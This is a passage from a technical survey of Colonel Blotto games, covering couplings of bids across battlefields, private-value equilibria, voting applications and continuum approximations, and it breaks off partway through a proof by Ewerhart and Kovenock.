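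Ewerhart and Kovenock extend this version of pairing to 2k battlefields, using a cube in k dimensions, which has 2k faces. They need k linked numbers y₁, …, yₖ that are each uniform on [−1, 1]. An ordinary sphere supplies them only when k is 2, because its surface area is proportional to the distance between planes only in three dimensions. For larger k, they use a surface on which

|y₀|ᵏ + |y₁|ᵏ + … + |yₖ|ᵏ = 1,

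with y₀ at least zero. This is half of what mathematicians call a sphere in the p-norm, here with p = k. The player draws a point from a uniform distribution on this surface and drops the coordinate y₀. Lines from the resulting point to the corners of the cube divide it into 2k pyramids, one for each face, and their volumes give the shares of the budget. Opposite faces get (1 + yⱼ)/(2k) and (1 − yⱼ)/(2k).

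With six battlefields, for example, |y₁|³ + |y₂|³ + |y₃|³ can't exceed 1. The player therefore never comes close to bidding ⅓ on three battlefields and nothing on the others, an allocation that independent pairs occasionally produce.

### Many battlefields of different value

*N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values* (Thomas, 2009) generalizes Laslier and Picard's construction to battlefields with different values by using a polygon with unequal sides. The player again splits the budget by the areas of the triangles that join P to the sides. However, the polygon needs a circle that touches every side, and for some sets of values no such polygon exists.

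The circle divides each side into two pieces at the point where it touches, and the two pieces that meet at a corner have the same length. If the number of sides is even, the odd-numbered sides therefore have the same total length as the even-numbered ones. This means the player must be able to split the battlefields into two sets with equal numbers of battlefields and equal total value. Thomas connects this requirement to the integer partitioning problem in computer science, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups as evenly as possible. Values of 1, 1, 1 and 2 cannot be split this way because their total is odd.

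With an odd number of sides, the two sets need only be close to equal. If any one side is removed and the remaining sides are assigned alternately to two sets, going around the polygon, the totals must differ by no more than the length of the removed side. The order therefore matters too, since no side can be longer than its two neighbors combined. Values of 1, 2, 3, 109, 110, 111 and 325 have no suitable order, because 325 is more than the next two largest values combined (110 + 111). Values can still differ widely. The 2008 electoral votes of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia have an order that works, with California's 55 between New York's 31 and Texas's 34.

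Equilibrium doesn't depend on finding such a polygon. Gross gave a method for the general symmetric case in a supplement to the 1950 memorandum, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*. There is also a simple way to reduce any number of battlefields to three groups when budgets are equal and no value is more than half the total:

1. Add battlefields to the first group until the next one would take its value above ½.
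2. Make that next battlefield a group of its own.
3. Put all the remaining battlefields in the last group.

No group is then worth more than ½, so the player can use the hemisphere to choose each group's bid, then divide it among the group's battlefields in proportion to value. A group worth V gets a bid uniform on [0, 2V], so a battlefield worth vⱼ gets a bid uniform on [0, 2vⱼ]. If one group is worth exactly ½, the triangle collapses to a line segment, and the player instead draws that group's bid uniformly from [0, 1] and divides the rest of the budget among the other battlefields in proportion to value.

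If the battlefields are worth 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, grouping the last three gives groups worth 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Bids on the last three battlefields are always in the ratio 4:3:2, so they rise and fall together. A higher bid on one battlefield must be offset by lower bids elsewhere, but not on every other battlefield. Perchet and colleagues use this kind of grouping in their algorithm for sampling couplings.

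### When a coupling exists

Bid distributions whose means add up to the budget don't always have a coupling that keeps the total constant. Perchet and colleagues give the example of three variables that are each 0 or 1 with probability ½. Their total averages 1.5 but is always a whole number, so it can't be constant.

For the bids that arise in Blotto games, the only obstacle is a single bid that is too large. Suppose the bid on battlefield j is zero with probability 1 − qⱼ and otherwise uniform on [0, bⱼ]. Perchet and colleagues prove that a coupling with a constant total exists exactly when every bⱼ satisfies

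bⱼ ≤ ½(q₁b₁ + … + qₙbₙ).

The right-hand side is the average total, which no single bid can exceed. The proof that this condition is also sufficient builds on a known theorem about distributions whose densities never increase.

With common values, bⱼ is 2vⱼ for both players. The stronger player's bids total 1 on average, and the weaker player's total r. The stronger player's bids therefore have a coupling exactly when no value exceeds ½. The weaker player's bids have one exactly when no value exceeds r/2, which is the stricter condition given earlier.

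Values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 meet this condition only if r is at least 0.9. If r is 0.8, the General Lotto solution has the weaker player bid more than 0.8, its entire budget, on the most valuable battlefield in almost 9% of draws. The weaker player's equilibrium bids must therefore follow some other distribution, even though the stronger player could still combine its General Lotto bids into allocations that always add up to its budget.

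When values are player-specific, both players' bids on a given battlefield still have the same maximum in the General Lotto solution. A coupling exists for both players exactly when none of these maximums exceeds the smaller budget. The maximums depend on the shadow prices, so if a game has several General Lotto equilibria, each must be checked separately. Perchet and colleagues give a simpler condition that is sufficient when the players' values are similar and approaches the r/2 limit as the values become identical, but they don't establish how sharp this condition is.

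### What the equilibria have in common

With equal budgets and three or more equal battlefields, all these constructions produce the same marginal distributions and so the same expected payoffs. Laslier and Picard show that the average variance of the bids within an allocation is also always 1/(3n²), because it depends only on the marginal distributions.

Other features of the allocations do depend on the coupling. In Laslier and Picard's model, where parties divide a budget among voters, the coupling affects how unequal the promises are. With 100 voters, the promise furthest from an equal share differs from it by 79% on average in the disk solution, but by 98% if the party uses independent pairs. In a large electorate, the fifth of voters with the smallest promises receive 5.3% of the budget on average in the disk solution and about 4% with independent pairs. Each party's expected vote is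 the same under both couplings.

Equilibrium also does little to narrow down which allocations a player might choose. Laslier and Picard prove that no equilibrium strategy bids more than 2/n, twice an equal share, on any of n equal battlefields. When players must bid in whole units, *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* finds that every allocation within that limit appears in some equilibrium. A single allocation with a bid above the limit would therefore be evidence against equilibrium play, but an unusual combination of bids within it would not.

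Weinstein suggests choosing among the equilibria of the equal-budget game by how robust they are when one player has slightly more resources. If players care only about expected total value, couplings with the same marginal distributions do equally well whatever the opponent's budget. Against any of them, an opponent with a budget of 1 + ε can win at most (1 + ε)/2 of the total value. But the coupling can matter in another game Weinstein describes, where players try to win two battlefields out of three.

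With equal budgets the two goals coincide, as noted earlier. But a slightly richer opponent will sometimes win all three battlefields, and the third win is then worth nothing extra. If there are no ties and the richer player spends everything, that player's chance of winning at least two battlefields is

expected number of wins − 1 − chance of winning all three.

The poorer player's marginal distributions determine the expected number of wins against any given allocation, but not how often the richer player wastes a win by taking all three battlefields, which depends on the coupling.

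## Private values: a player's best response, and the case of two battlefields

When values are private, a player can follow a fixed rule and still be hard to predict, like the firms in the earlier advertising example. Each type then has to find its best single allocation.

In the basic version of this game, each player privately learns a list of values v = (v₁, …, vₙ) before bidding. Each list is drawn independently of the others from a distribution that everyone knows. If all opponents follow the same bidding rule and the battlefields are alike before values are drawn, the highest opposing bid has the same cumulative distribution, F, on every battlefield.

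### The best response

If ties have probability zero, a bid of xⱼ wins battlefield j with probability F(xⱼ). A player with values v therefore chooses bids to maximize

v₁F(x₁) + … + vₙF(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ 1.

Let f be the density of F, which is the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the bid. At the best allocation, every positive bid satisfies

vⱼf(xⱼ) = λ(v).

The left-hand side is the expected gain from the last bit of budget spent on battlefield j, which is the battlefield's value times the extra chance of winning it. If this gain were larger on one battlefield than on another, the player could do better by moving a little of the budget to the one with the larger gain. At the best allocation the gains are therefore equal, and their common level, λ(v), is the shadow price of the budget, which depends on the player's type. The player bids nothing on a battlefield where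 even the first bit of budget would gain less than λ(v).

With known values, the condition was vG′(x) = λ, which looks almost the same. But the opponent's bids were uniform, so the slope was constant and every bid in the range satisfied the condition. Suppose instead that f falls as the bid rises, so that each addition to a bid raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. F is then strictly concave, and only one bid satisfies the condition for a given λ(v):

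xⱼ = f⁻¹(λ(v)/vⱼ),

where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f. The bids must add up to 1, and this requirement determines λ(v).

For example, let F(x) = √x for bids between 0 and 1. The density is 1/(2√x), so the condition gives xⱼ = vⱼ²/(4λ²). Making the bids add up to 1 then gives

xⱼ = vⱼ²/(v₁² + … + vₙ²).

A player with values (3, 2, 1) bids 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, or about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. This gives an expected payoff of 3.74, compared with 3.46 from an even split and 3 from putting everything on the first battlefield.

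### Why a type need not randomize

If F is strictly concave and all the values are positive, each type has at most one best allocation. If a player had two, the allocation halfway between them would also be within the budget. On any battlefield where the two bids differ, the halfway bid would win with a higher probability than the average of the two bids' probabilities. The halfway allocation would therefore give a higher expected payoff than either, so neither could have been the best.

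Opponents still face random bids because they don't know the player's type, whereas the randomness comes from mixing when values are known. In the example, a player with values (3, 2, 1) bids 0.64 on the first battlefield, and one with values (1, 2, 3) bids 0.07.

The drawback is that players can no longer choose how to couple their bids across battlefields. Each type has one allocation, so the distribution of types determines which bids occur together.

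F need not be concave, and adding opponents can make it less so. Suppose each opponent's bid has the cumulative distribution G(x) = √x. Then F(x) is √x against one opponent, x against two and x^1.5 against three. With two or three opponents, adding a unit of budget to a large bid raises the chance of winning at least as much as adding it to a small one, so the best response is to put everything on the most valuable battlefield.

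### Only relative values matter

Multiplying all of a player's values by 10 multiplies the expected payoff from every allocation by 10, so the best allocation stays the same. The shadow price also rises tenfold, which leaves λ(v)/vⱼ unchanged. A player with values (30, 20, 10) therefore bids like one with values (3, 2, 1).

Bids therefore reflect how much a player values one battlefield relative to the others, but not how much the player cares overall. Against F(x) = √x, a player with values (2, 1, 1) bids 0.67 on the first battlefield, while one with values (20, 20, 20) bids 0.33. If these two players meet, the first player wins that battlefield even though the second values it ten times as much. Ewerhart and Kovenock point out that an equilibrium can be inefficient for this reason when players differ in how much they care overall.

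Other ways of settling disputes without money have the same limitation. Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Qualitative Voting*, considers rules that decide two yes-or-no issues, treating all voters alike and both issues alike. If such a rule gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences, someone who cares a lot about both issues must have the same chance of prevailing as someone who cares little about either, because otherwise the second voter would claim to care as much as the first.

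### Why there is no general solution

The shadow price makes each bid depend on the player's whole list of values. In the running example, a player who values the first battlefield at 3 bids 0.82 on it if the other two are worth 1 each, 0.64 if they are worth 2 and 1, and 0.33 if they are worth 3 each. Working out the distribution G of bids on one battlefield therefore requires knowing how a player's values vary together, as well as the distribution H of values for that battlefield.

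To test whether a rule is a symmetric equilibrium, we can apply it to the distribution of types to get G, raise G to the power N − 1 to get F, and work out every type's best response to F. The rule is a symmetric equilibrium if these best responses reproduce it, which makes it a fixed point.

Finding a fixed point is hard because the unknown is a function from n values to n bids, whereas in a single all-pay auction with private values the bid depends on only one number. Choosing a convenient G and working backward doesn't avoid the difficulty, because every type's bids must add up to 1 and the types must occur with the right frequencies to produce G.

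Ewerhart and Kovenock wrote in 2021 that no general solution was known, even when F is smooth and strictly concave. Little had changed by September 2026, when Bichler and Ghosh described earlier work on equilibria in Blotto games, including those with incomplete information, as limited to analytically tractable cases (*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*).

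### Two players and two battlefields

The case of two battlefields has a complete solution, in which each player puts the whole budget on the battlefield they value more. Hortala-Vallve derived it for a voting game in which two people with opposite views on two issues each divide a fixed number of votes between the issues. In his example, Anna and John are choosing a film and a restaurant for a first date and disagree about both. Anna cares more about the restaurant and John about the film. Each puts every vote on the issue they care about more, so they eat where Anna wants and see the film John wants.

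The solution works because each player wins exactly one of the two battlefields (counting a tie as half a win) when both spend their whole budgets. A player's choice affects only which battlefield they win.

Let p be the probability of winning the first battlefield, with ties counted in the same way. The probability of winning the second is 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

pv₁ + (1 − p)v₂ = v₂ + p(v₁ − v₂).

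If v₁ is larger than v₂, the player wants p to be as high as possible. Raising the bid on the first battlefield never reduces p, so a bid of 1 there is weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any other bid and is sometimes better. For example, if the opponent also bids 1 there, a bid of 1 ties, whereas any lower bid loses.

This argument doesn't depend on the distribution of types, so the advice is the same even if the players draw their values from different distributions or are wrong about each other's. But it holds only if the opponent spends everything. An opponent who bid only 0.3 on each battlefield would lose both to an even split, but only one to a concentrated bid. Hortala-Vallve's voters can't underspend in this way because they must use all their votes.

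A player who values both battlefields equally gets the same payoff from every allocation that spends the whole budget. The choice can still affect the opponent's payoff. If the indifferent player splits the budget evenly, an opponent who values one battlefield more is certain to win that battlefield.

### A numerical case

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, tested this game in a laboratory with values that always added up to 600. Consider a player with values of 350 and 250 whose opponent is equally likely to put everything on either battlefield. If the player puts everything on the first, they either win it, for 350, or tie on both, for 300, which averages 325. If the player bids in proportion to the values, 0.58 and 0.42, the opponent wins the battlefield they chose and the player wins the other. The player then gets 250 or 350 with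 equal probability, which averages 300.

Concentrating on one battlefield doesn't always produce the highest total payoff. Suppose player A values the two battlefields at 50 and 550, and player B values them at 250 and 350. Both bet everything on the second battlefield, tie on both and get 300 each. If A won the second battlefield and B won the first, the total would rise from 600 to 800, but B would get only 250 instead of 300. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer calculate that, averaged over the possible values, equilibrium play achieves 82% of the largest possible gain over tossing a coin for each battlefield.

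Subjects chose the dominant strategy 40% of the time in the first of 50 rounds and almost 90% in the last. Many began by dividing their votes roughly in proportion to their values. Subjects with a strong favorite tended to concentrate their votes on it from the start, and most of the later improvement came from those whose two values were closer together.

### A third player

With three players, losing one battlefield no longer guarantees winning the other, and concentrating on the favorite is no longer weakly dominant. Ewerhart and Kovenock give an example in which all of a player's opponents put everything on the first battlefield. Suppose there are two opponents and the player's values are 6 and 4. If the player also puts everything on the first battlefield, all three tie there and tie at zero on the second, for an expected payoff of 10/3. Putting everything on the second battlefield wins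 it, for a payoff of 4. With N players and all opponents on the first battlefield, switching to the second is better whenever it is worth more than 1/(N − 1) times as much as the first.

Bidding everything on one battlefield can still be an equilibrium, because opponents with private values will not usually all choose the same one. If each of the two opponents is equally likely to favor either battlefield, the player with values 6 and 4 expects 3.83 from bidding everything on the first and 2.83 from bidding everything on the second. If the player splits the bid, they win only a battlefield that both opponents leave empty, and expect 2.5.

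Hortala-Vallve also studied a three-person committee, where votes for the same side are added together, so the game is no longer a Blotto game. He found that concentrating votes is still an equilibrium, but so is dividing them evenly between the two issues, which gives the same results as ordinary majority voting.

### When concentrating is an equilibrium

Ewerhart and Kovenock prove that it is an equilibrium for all players to put everything on their favorite battlefield if

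n ≤ 1/(1 − (1/N)^(1/(N−1))).

The players' values can come from different distributions, but each distribution must be symmetric across battlefields and rule out ties between a player's values. If n is above the bound, the strategy fails for some distributions that meet these conditions.

| Players (N) | Bound | Most battlefields allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.02 | 3 |
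| 10 | 4.43 | 4 |
| 100 | 22.00 | 22 |

The condition vⱼf(xⱼ) = λ(v) doesn't help prove this, because opponents bid only 0 or 1 on any battlefield and F is flat in between. But the flatness makes deviations easy to check. Any bid strictly between 0 and 1 wins if all the opponents bid 0 on that battlefield and loses otherwise, so a bid of 0.01 is as good as one of 0.99. A player who doesn't bid everything on one battlefield should therefore bid a positive amount on all of them.

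Each opponent favors a given battlefield with probability 1/n, so all N − 1 of them leave it empty with probability

q = (1 − 1/n)^(N−1).

Spreading the budget is most attractive to a player who values all the battlefields almost equally and so cares only about how many they win. If everyone concentrates, each player wins n/N battlefields on average, by symmetry. A player who spreads instead wins nq on average. Concentrating is therefore at least as good if q ≤ 1/N, which rearranges to the bound. Spreading is even less attractive to a player with a stronger favorite.

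With ten players and four battlefields, for example, q is 0.075. A player with almost equal values wins 0.4 battlefields on average by concentrating and 0.3 by spreading. With three players and three battlefields, q is 4/9, and such a player wins 1 battlefield on average by concentrating and 1.33 by spreading.

For any fixed number of battlefields, concentrating becomes an equilibrium once there are enough players, because few battlefields then remain empty. This takes five players with three battlefields and nine with four. In Adamo and Matros's game with private budgets, by contrast, every player competes for every prize.

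The bound must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, including those with almost equal values. Concentrating can still be an equilibrium above the bound if all types have a strong enough favorite. With two players and three battlefields, comparing the same payoffs shows that this requires a player's favorite to be worth at least twice as much as the other two battlefields combined. In the advertising example, the other two markets were worth 1 each, so the threshold is 4.

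## A continuum of battlefields

Private values are hard to analyze because the shadow price differs from type to type. These differences shrink as the number of battlefields grows, because two players who each draw a thousand values from the same distribution will have nearly the same mix of high and low values. In the limit, there is a continuum of battlefields of negligible size, every player has the same mix, and the equilibrium has a simple formula.

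### How averages become exact

The battlefields are now the points on a line from 0 to 1. Sums over battlefields become averages along the line, so the budget allows an average bid of 1. A bid of 2 is then twice an equal share, and corresponds to a bid of 2/n in the game with n battlefields.

Suppose first that all battlefields have the same known value. If a player draws n bids independently and uniformly from [0, 2], the average bid has a standard deviation of about 0.58/√n. That is 18% of the budget for ten battlefields, 6% for a hundred and 0.06% for a million. In the continuum this variation disappears, so bids that meet the budget on average also meet it in every draw. The Blotto game and the General Lotto game therefore become the same game, and players no longer have to find a coupling.

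Drawing bids independently at every point of a line raises technical problems in probability theory, but the player can avoid them by using a single random number. The player draws s uniformly from [0, 1] and, at each point t, bids twice the fractional part of t + s. The bid at any given point is uniform on [0, 2], and the average along the line is exactly 1 for every s.

Uniform bids on [0, 2] are an equilibrium for the same reason as before. A weaker player with budget r leaves a random share 1 − r of the battlefields empty and bids uniformly on [0, 2] on the rest. This works for any r above zero, whereas with n equal battlefields it works only if r is at least 2/n. With 100 equal battlefields, that excludes only players with less than 2% of their rival's budget. The continuum is therefore seldom needed as an approximation when two players have common values, because the same bids are usually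 an exact equilibrium of the finite game.

### Promises to voters

The classic use of such a model is an election in which each voter is a battlefield and each campaign promise is a bid. Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, assumes that voters are alike except for what the candidates offer them. Each candidate can choose any probability distribution of non-negative offers with mean 1, and draws every voter's offer from it independently. Voters are sincere, meaning that they vote according to which offers they prefer and ignore each candidate's chances of winning.

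Kovenock and Roberson point out that a model of this kind can describe either one battlefield with a random bid or a continuum of identical battlefields, where the distribution gives the share of battlefields that receive each bid. On the second reading, the candidate's promises always cost exactly the available budget.

With two candidates, offers are uniform on [0, 2]. Each candidate therefore offers a quarter of the voters less than half an equal share, even though neither has any reason to prefer one voter to another.

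More candidates make the offers more unequal. Suppose there are N candidates, each voter votes for the one with the best offer, and each candidate wants as many votes as possible. In a symmetric equilibrium the chance of winning a voter must again be proportional to the offer, so

G(x)ᴺ⁻¹ = x/N for offers between 0 and N.

No candidate can then win more than 1/N of the votes with offers that average 1. The median offer is 1 with two candidates and 0.75 with three. With ten it is 0.02, so half the voters are offered less than 2% of an equal share.

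Myerson also compares approval voting, the single transferable vote and rules under which voters rank the candidates. Candidates make the most unequal promises under rules that can guarantee minority representation in multi-seat elections.

The incentive to favor small groups can even defeat a project that would benefit everyone. In *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, Myerson (1999) supposes that a government can either hand out an average of 1 euro per voter or spend the same money on a public good worth B euros to each voter. If each voter has one vote and there are N equally serious candidates, all of them promising the public good is an equilibrium only if B is greater than N. With five candidates and a public good worth 4 euros, one candidate could instead promise 4.50 euros to 22% of the voters and win, because the other four would get 19.5% each.

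### The rule for private values

Each player now draws a value for every battlefield independently from H, a continuous distribution with an upper limit. Players don't know each other's values for any particular battlefield, but they know that each player values a share H(v) of the battlefields at v or less, because random variation averages out for values as it does for bids. Everyone therefore faces the same budgeting problem, and λ is a single constant.

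With λ fixed, a player can choose its bid on each battlefield separately, as if in an all-pay auction where each unit bid costs λ. Amann and Leininger (1996) analyzed the two-bidder all-pay auction with private values, including cases where the bidders have different beliefs about each other. The standard argument for N bidders who draw their values from the same distribution is as follows.

Suppose all players use the same increasing rule x(v). A player with value v who bids as if the value were z outbids all rivals whose values are below z. The expected gain, net of the budget used, is

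vH(z)ᴺ⁻¹ − λx(z).

For the rule to be an equilibrium, this must be largest at z = v. Raising z slightly adds v times the increase in H(z)ᴺ⁻¹ to the expected winnings and λ times the increase in x(z) to the cost, so the two must be equal at z = v. Adding up these increases from a value of zero, where the bid is zero, gives

x(v) = (1/λ) ∫₀ᵛ t d[H(t)ᴺ⁻¹].

The integral is the ordinary all-pay auction bid. It averages the highest rival value t over the cases in which t is below v, counting the other cases as zero. The budget requires x(v) to average 1, so λ equals the average all-pay bid. A Blotto player therefore scales all the auction bids by the same factor to fit the budget.

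No allocation has higher total winnings than this rule. Bidding on a battlefield of value v as if its value were some z below v gives up winnings worth more than λ times the budget saved, and bidding as if z were above v adds winnings worth less than λ times the extra budget spent. The rule therefore maximizes winnings minus λ times the bid on every battlefield. An alternative with higher total winnings would have to spend more on average than the budget allows.

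For two players with values uniform on [0, 1], the all-pay bid is v²/2. Its average is 1/6, so λ = 1/6 and

x(v) = 3v².

Bids run from 0 to 3. A bid of x wins if the rival's value is below √(x/3), so the chance of winning is F(x) = √(x/3), with density f(x) = 1/(2√(3x)). At x = 3v² the density is 1/(6v), so vf(x) is 1/6 for every v, as the condition from the previous section requires.

With N players and the same uniform values, the rule becomes x(v) = (N + 1)vᴺ. As the number of players grows, each concentrates more on the battlefields they value most.

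| Players | Rule | Bid when the value is 0.5 | Budget spent on the most valued tenth of battlefields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3v² | 0.75 | 27% |
| 3 | 4v³ | 0.50 | 34% |
| 10 | 11v¹⁰ | 0.01 | 69% |

In this equilibrium f(x) always equals λ/v, which falls as the value and the bid rise. F is therefore concave for any number of players and any continuous H. This means the earlier concern that extra opponents might make F convex doesn't apply here, and no one has a reason to put everything on one battlefield.

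### Comparison with known values

If both players knew that they shared the same values, again spread evenly between 0 and 1, their bids on a battlefield worth v would be uniformly distributed on [0, 4v], with an average of 2v. With private values, a player bids less than 2v on battlefields worth less than ⅔ to them and more than 2v on the others. A low private value means the rival probably values that battlefield more, so a bid there is more likely to be wasted.

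The two kinds of equilibrium converge when private values hardly differ. If two players' values are uniform between 1 and 1.1, the rule gives a bid of 0 at the lowest value, 0.99 at the midpoint and 2.03 at the top. To the rival, these bids look almost exactly like draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 2]. Small private differences in value therefore make bids about as unpredictable as deliberate randomizing would, although each player follows a fixed rule. Players bid almost nothing on their lowest-valued battlefields, even though these are worth over 90% as much as their highest-valued ones.

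Private values also let both players gain. Since both use the same increasing rule, each battlefield goes to the player who values it more. With uniform values on [0, 1], each player wins battlefields worth ⅓ on average, compared with ¼ if a coin toss settled every battlefield. Equilibrium play captures all of the possible gain over coin tosses, whereas it captures 82% in Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer's game with two battlefields. As before, this efficiency would disappear if one player valued every battlefield much more than the other did.

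### Related models of average budgets

No published paper appears to state this private-value rule for a Blotto game. The closest result comes from online advertising, where a company may enter thousands of auctions with one campaign budget. In *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets*, Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2021) study bidders whose spending must stay within budget on average. They note that Google lets advertisers spend up to twice their daily budget in a day, as long as the month's total stays within the limit.

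In their equilibrium, each bidder divides all values by a number of at least 1 and then bids as in an ordinary auction without budgets, given that rivals have scaled down their values too. Balseiro and colleagues prove that the same scaling works in a broad class of auctions in which the highest bidder wins, including first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions. These auctions all raise the same expected revenue.

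Unlike a Blotto player, an advertiser keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Suppose two bidders enter many all-pay auctions, with values uniform between 0 and 60 and an average budget of 1. Without the budget, their bids would average 10, so they divide their values by 10, and their bids then run from 0 to 3, exactly as in the Blotto game. If values only went up to 3, bids would average 0.5 and the bidders would leave half the budget unspent, whereas Blotto players would scale their bids up to spend everything.

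Balseiro and colleagues also let bidders differ in their budgets and in the kinds of items they want, so each type of bidder can have its own scaling factor. Scaling factors would also differ in a Blotto continuum if some players valued a few battlefields much more than the rest and others valued them more evenly. In a continuum, λ is the same for everyone only if all players have the same mix of values and the same budget.

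The model in Hwang, Koh and Lu (2023), *Constrained contests with a continuum of battles*, is closer to Blotto in form. Two players draw a bid for each of a continuum of battlefields, following Myerson, but they pay what they bid. Liu, Qin and Wang (2025), in *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints*, classify this model as one in which players know each other's values, and say that its continuum approximates a large finite number of items.

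Hwang and colleagues find that giving both players the same budget can make them spend more in total than they would with no budget limit. Suppose every battlefield is worth 2 to one player and 1 to the other. Without budgets, the first bids 0.5 on average and the second, who often bids zero, averages 0.25. If neither may bid more than 0.45 on average, both bid uniformly on [0, 0.9], and their combined spending rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The limit holds back the stronger player, so the weaker one has more reason to compete. Hwang and colleagues also show that budgets proportional to the players' values prevent this increase.

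### Returning to a finite number of battlefields

A player can use continuum bids in a real Blotto game by drawing them independently and then scaling them all by the same factor so that they add up to the budget. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto and Lottery Blotto Games*, analyze this method for two players with known values, using bids from the General Lotto solution. The players may differ in both their values and their budgets.

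They prove that the strategies form an ε-equilibrium when payoffs are measured as a share of the total value at stake, with ε at most of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of battlefields needed for a given ε grows in proportion to ε⁻² ln(1/ε), so cutting the guaranteed ε from 10% to 1% takes about 200 times as many. The theorem requires upper and lower limits on battlefield values that don't change with n, so that no battlefield dominates. The constant in the bound depends on these limits and on the budgets, and the guarantee is weaker when values or budgets are very unequal.

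The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to differ from its mean. With many battlefields, the scaling factor is almost always close to 1, so the rescaled bids have nearly the same marginal distributions as the original ones. A standard convergence theorem would then require n of order ε⁻⁴ for the guarantee. Vu and colleagues get the better rate by using how the rescaled bids relate to the original ones.

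Bichler and Ghosh observe that this kind of guarantee improves only with the number of battlefields, so players of a particular game can't choose how accurate to be. The method is most useful when values are player-specific or no exact coupling is available.

With private values, a player's total bid varies with the player's values. In the two-player example with uniform values, the bids 3v² add up to the budget only if the squares of a player's values average ⅓. For n independent values, the standard deviation of the sum of squares is about 0.89/√n of its mean, which is 52% for three battlefields, 9% for a hundred and 0.9% for ten thousand. Even with many battlefields, the unscaled bids would exceed the budget about half the time, so players again have to rescale them.

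Rescaling lowers a player's payoff by less than one would expect from these percentages. Against a rival whose bids follow the continuum distribution, the best reply is proportional to v², except that no bid needs to exceed 3. A player who rescales with 100 battlefields loses less than 1% of the continuum payoff on average, because lucky draws of the values nearly offset unlucky ones.

There appears to be no published error bound for private values, but one of the same order follows from the concavity of F. If the scaling factor is within a small fraction η of 1, rescaling changes the probability that a given rival bids below any fixed level by at most about η. The continuum bids are independent and bounded, so by Hoeffding's inequality the scaling factor is very unlikely to differ from 1 by much more than √(ln n/n). Rescaling a player's own bids lowers that player's payoff by a similarly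 small amount. For a fixed number of players, the most that anyone can gain by deviating, averaged over the values they might draw, therefore shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n/n).

This bound doesn't cover every type. A player whose squared values average only 0.2 would bid 5 on a battlefield worth 1, although rivals with typical values bid little more than 3. That player could do noticeably better by moving the excess to other battlefields. Such lists of values are rare with hundreds of battlefields but common with three or four. With so few battlefields, an exact equilibrium requires a different approach, such as choosing a distribution of values whose squares always have the same sum.

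## Private values with three or more battlefields

With three battlefields, the continuum rule holds exactly if the squares of a player's values always have the same sum. In the basic example, which Kovenock and Roberson published in 2011, two players have equal budgets, and each player's values are the coordinates of a random point on a sphere.

### Values on a sphere

Take a sphere of radius 1 centered on the origin, and keep only the eighth of its surface where no coordinate is negative. Each player independently draws a point from this surface, with equal areas equally likely. The coordinates of the point are the player's values, so

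v₁² + v₂² + v₃² = 1.

In equilibrium, each player bids vⱼ² on battlefield j. These bids use exactly the whole budget for every type.

A bid's chance of winning a battlefield depends on the distribution of the rival's value for that battlefield. As with Gross and Wagner's hemisphere, the area of a sphere between two parallel planes depends only on the distance between them. The eighth of the sphere contains a quarter of every such band, so each value is uniform on [0, 1]. The rival bids x or less when their value is √x or less, so a bid of x wins with probability F(x) = √x.

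It takes one line of algebra to show that no other allocation does as well. The square (v − √x)² is never negative, so

v√x ≤ (v² + x)/2.

The left-hand side is the expected gain from bidding x on a battlefield worth v. Over the three battlefields, the squared values add up to 1 and the bids add up to at most 1, so no allocation gives an expected total gain above 1. The two sides are equal only if x = v² on every battlefield, so bidding v² is the only best reply.

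For example, a player with values (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) should bid 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Other allocations earn less.

| Allocation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 (equilibrium) | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (in proportion to the values) | 0.99 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.96 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.94 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |

Putting everything on one favorite is a poor choice here, although it is best with two battlefields. The player wins ⅔ for certain but gives up another battlefield worth just as much.

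In the game with known, equal values, bids are uniform on [0, ⅔]. With private values, half the bids on any battlefield are below ¼, but bids range up to 1. About 55% of types bid more than ⅔ on some battlefield.

### Why the rule fits the budget

In an all-pay auction with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v bids v²/2. On the sphere, the three all-pay bids add up to ½ for every type. Doubling them uses the whole budget, so every type has the same shadow price, λ = ½. The doubled bid, v², is also the continuum rule, since a bid of 3v² in the continuum corresponds to v² with three battlefields.

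If the three values were independent, types would have to scale their bids by different factors, which would change the distribution of bids and therefore the best reply.

The distribution of types thus replaces the coupling used when values are known. Gross and Wagner's player also draws a random point on a sphere, but as part of the strategy, to link three bids with the right marginal distributions. In Kovenock and Roberson's example, the values are drawn jointly before play begins, so a player who follows a fixed rule doesn't need to randomize further.

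### More players and more battlefields

Ewerhart and Kovenock extend the example to N players and n battlefields, provided that there are more battlefields than players. Their rule is to bid vⱼᵖ on battlefield j, where

p = (n − 1)/(n − N).

The values come from a p-norm Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to divide 1 into n random shares. The density of the shares b₁, …, bₙ is proportional to (b₁ × … × bₙ)^(α−1), and a smaller α makes very unequal shares more common. Raising each share to the power 1/p gives the values, so vⱼᵖ = bⱼ and

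v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ = 1.

Ewerhart and Kovenock set α = 1/(n − 1). The proof that the rule is an equilibrium has four steps.

1. **One opponent's bid.** If opponents follow the rule, their bids are the Dirichlet shares themselves. The density of a single share is proportional to b^(α−1)(1 − b)^((n−1)α−1). Because (n − 1)α is 1, the second factor disappears, and G(b) = b^α.
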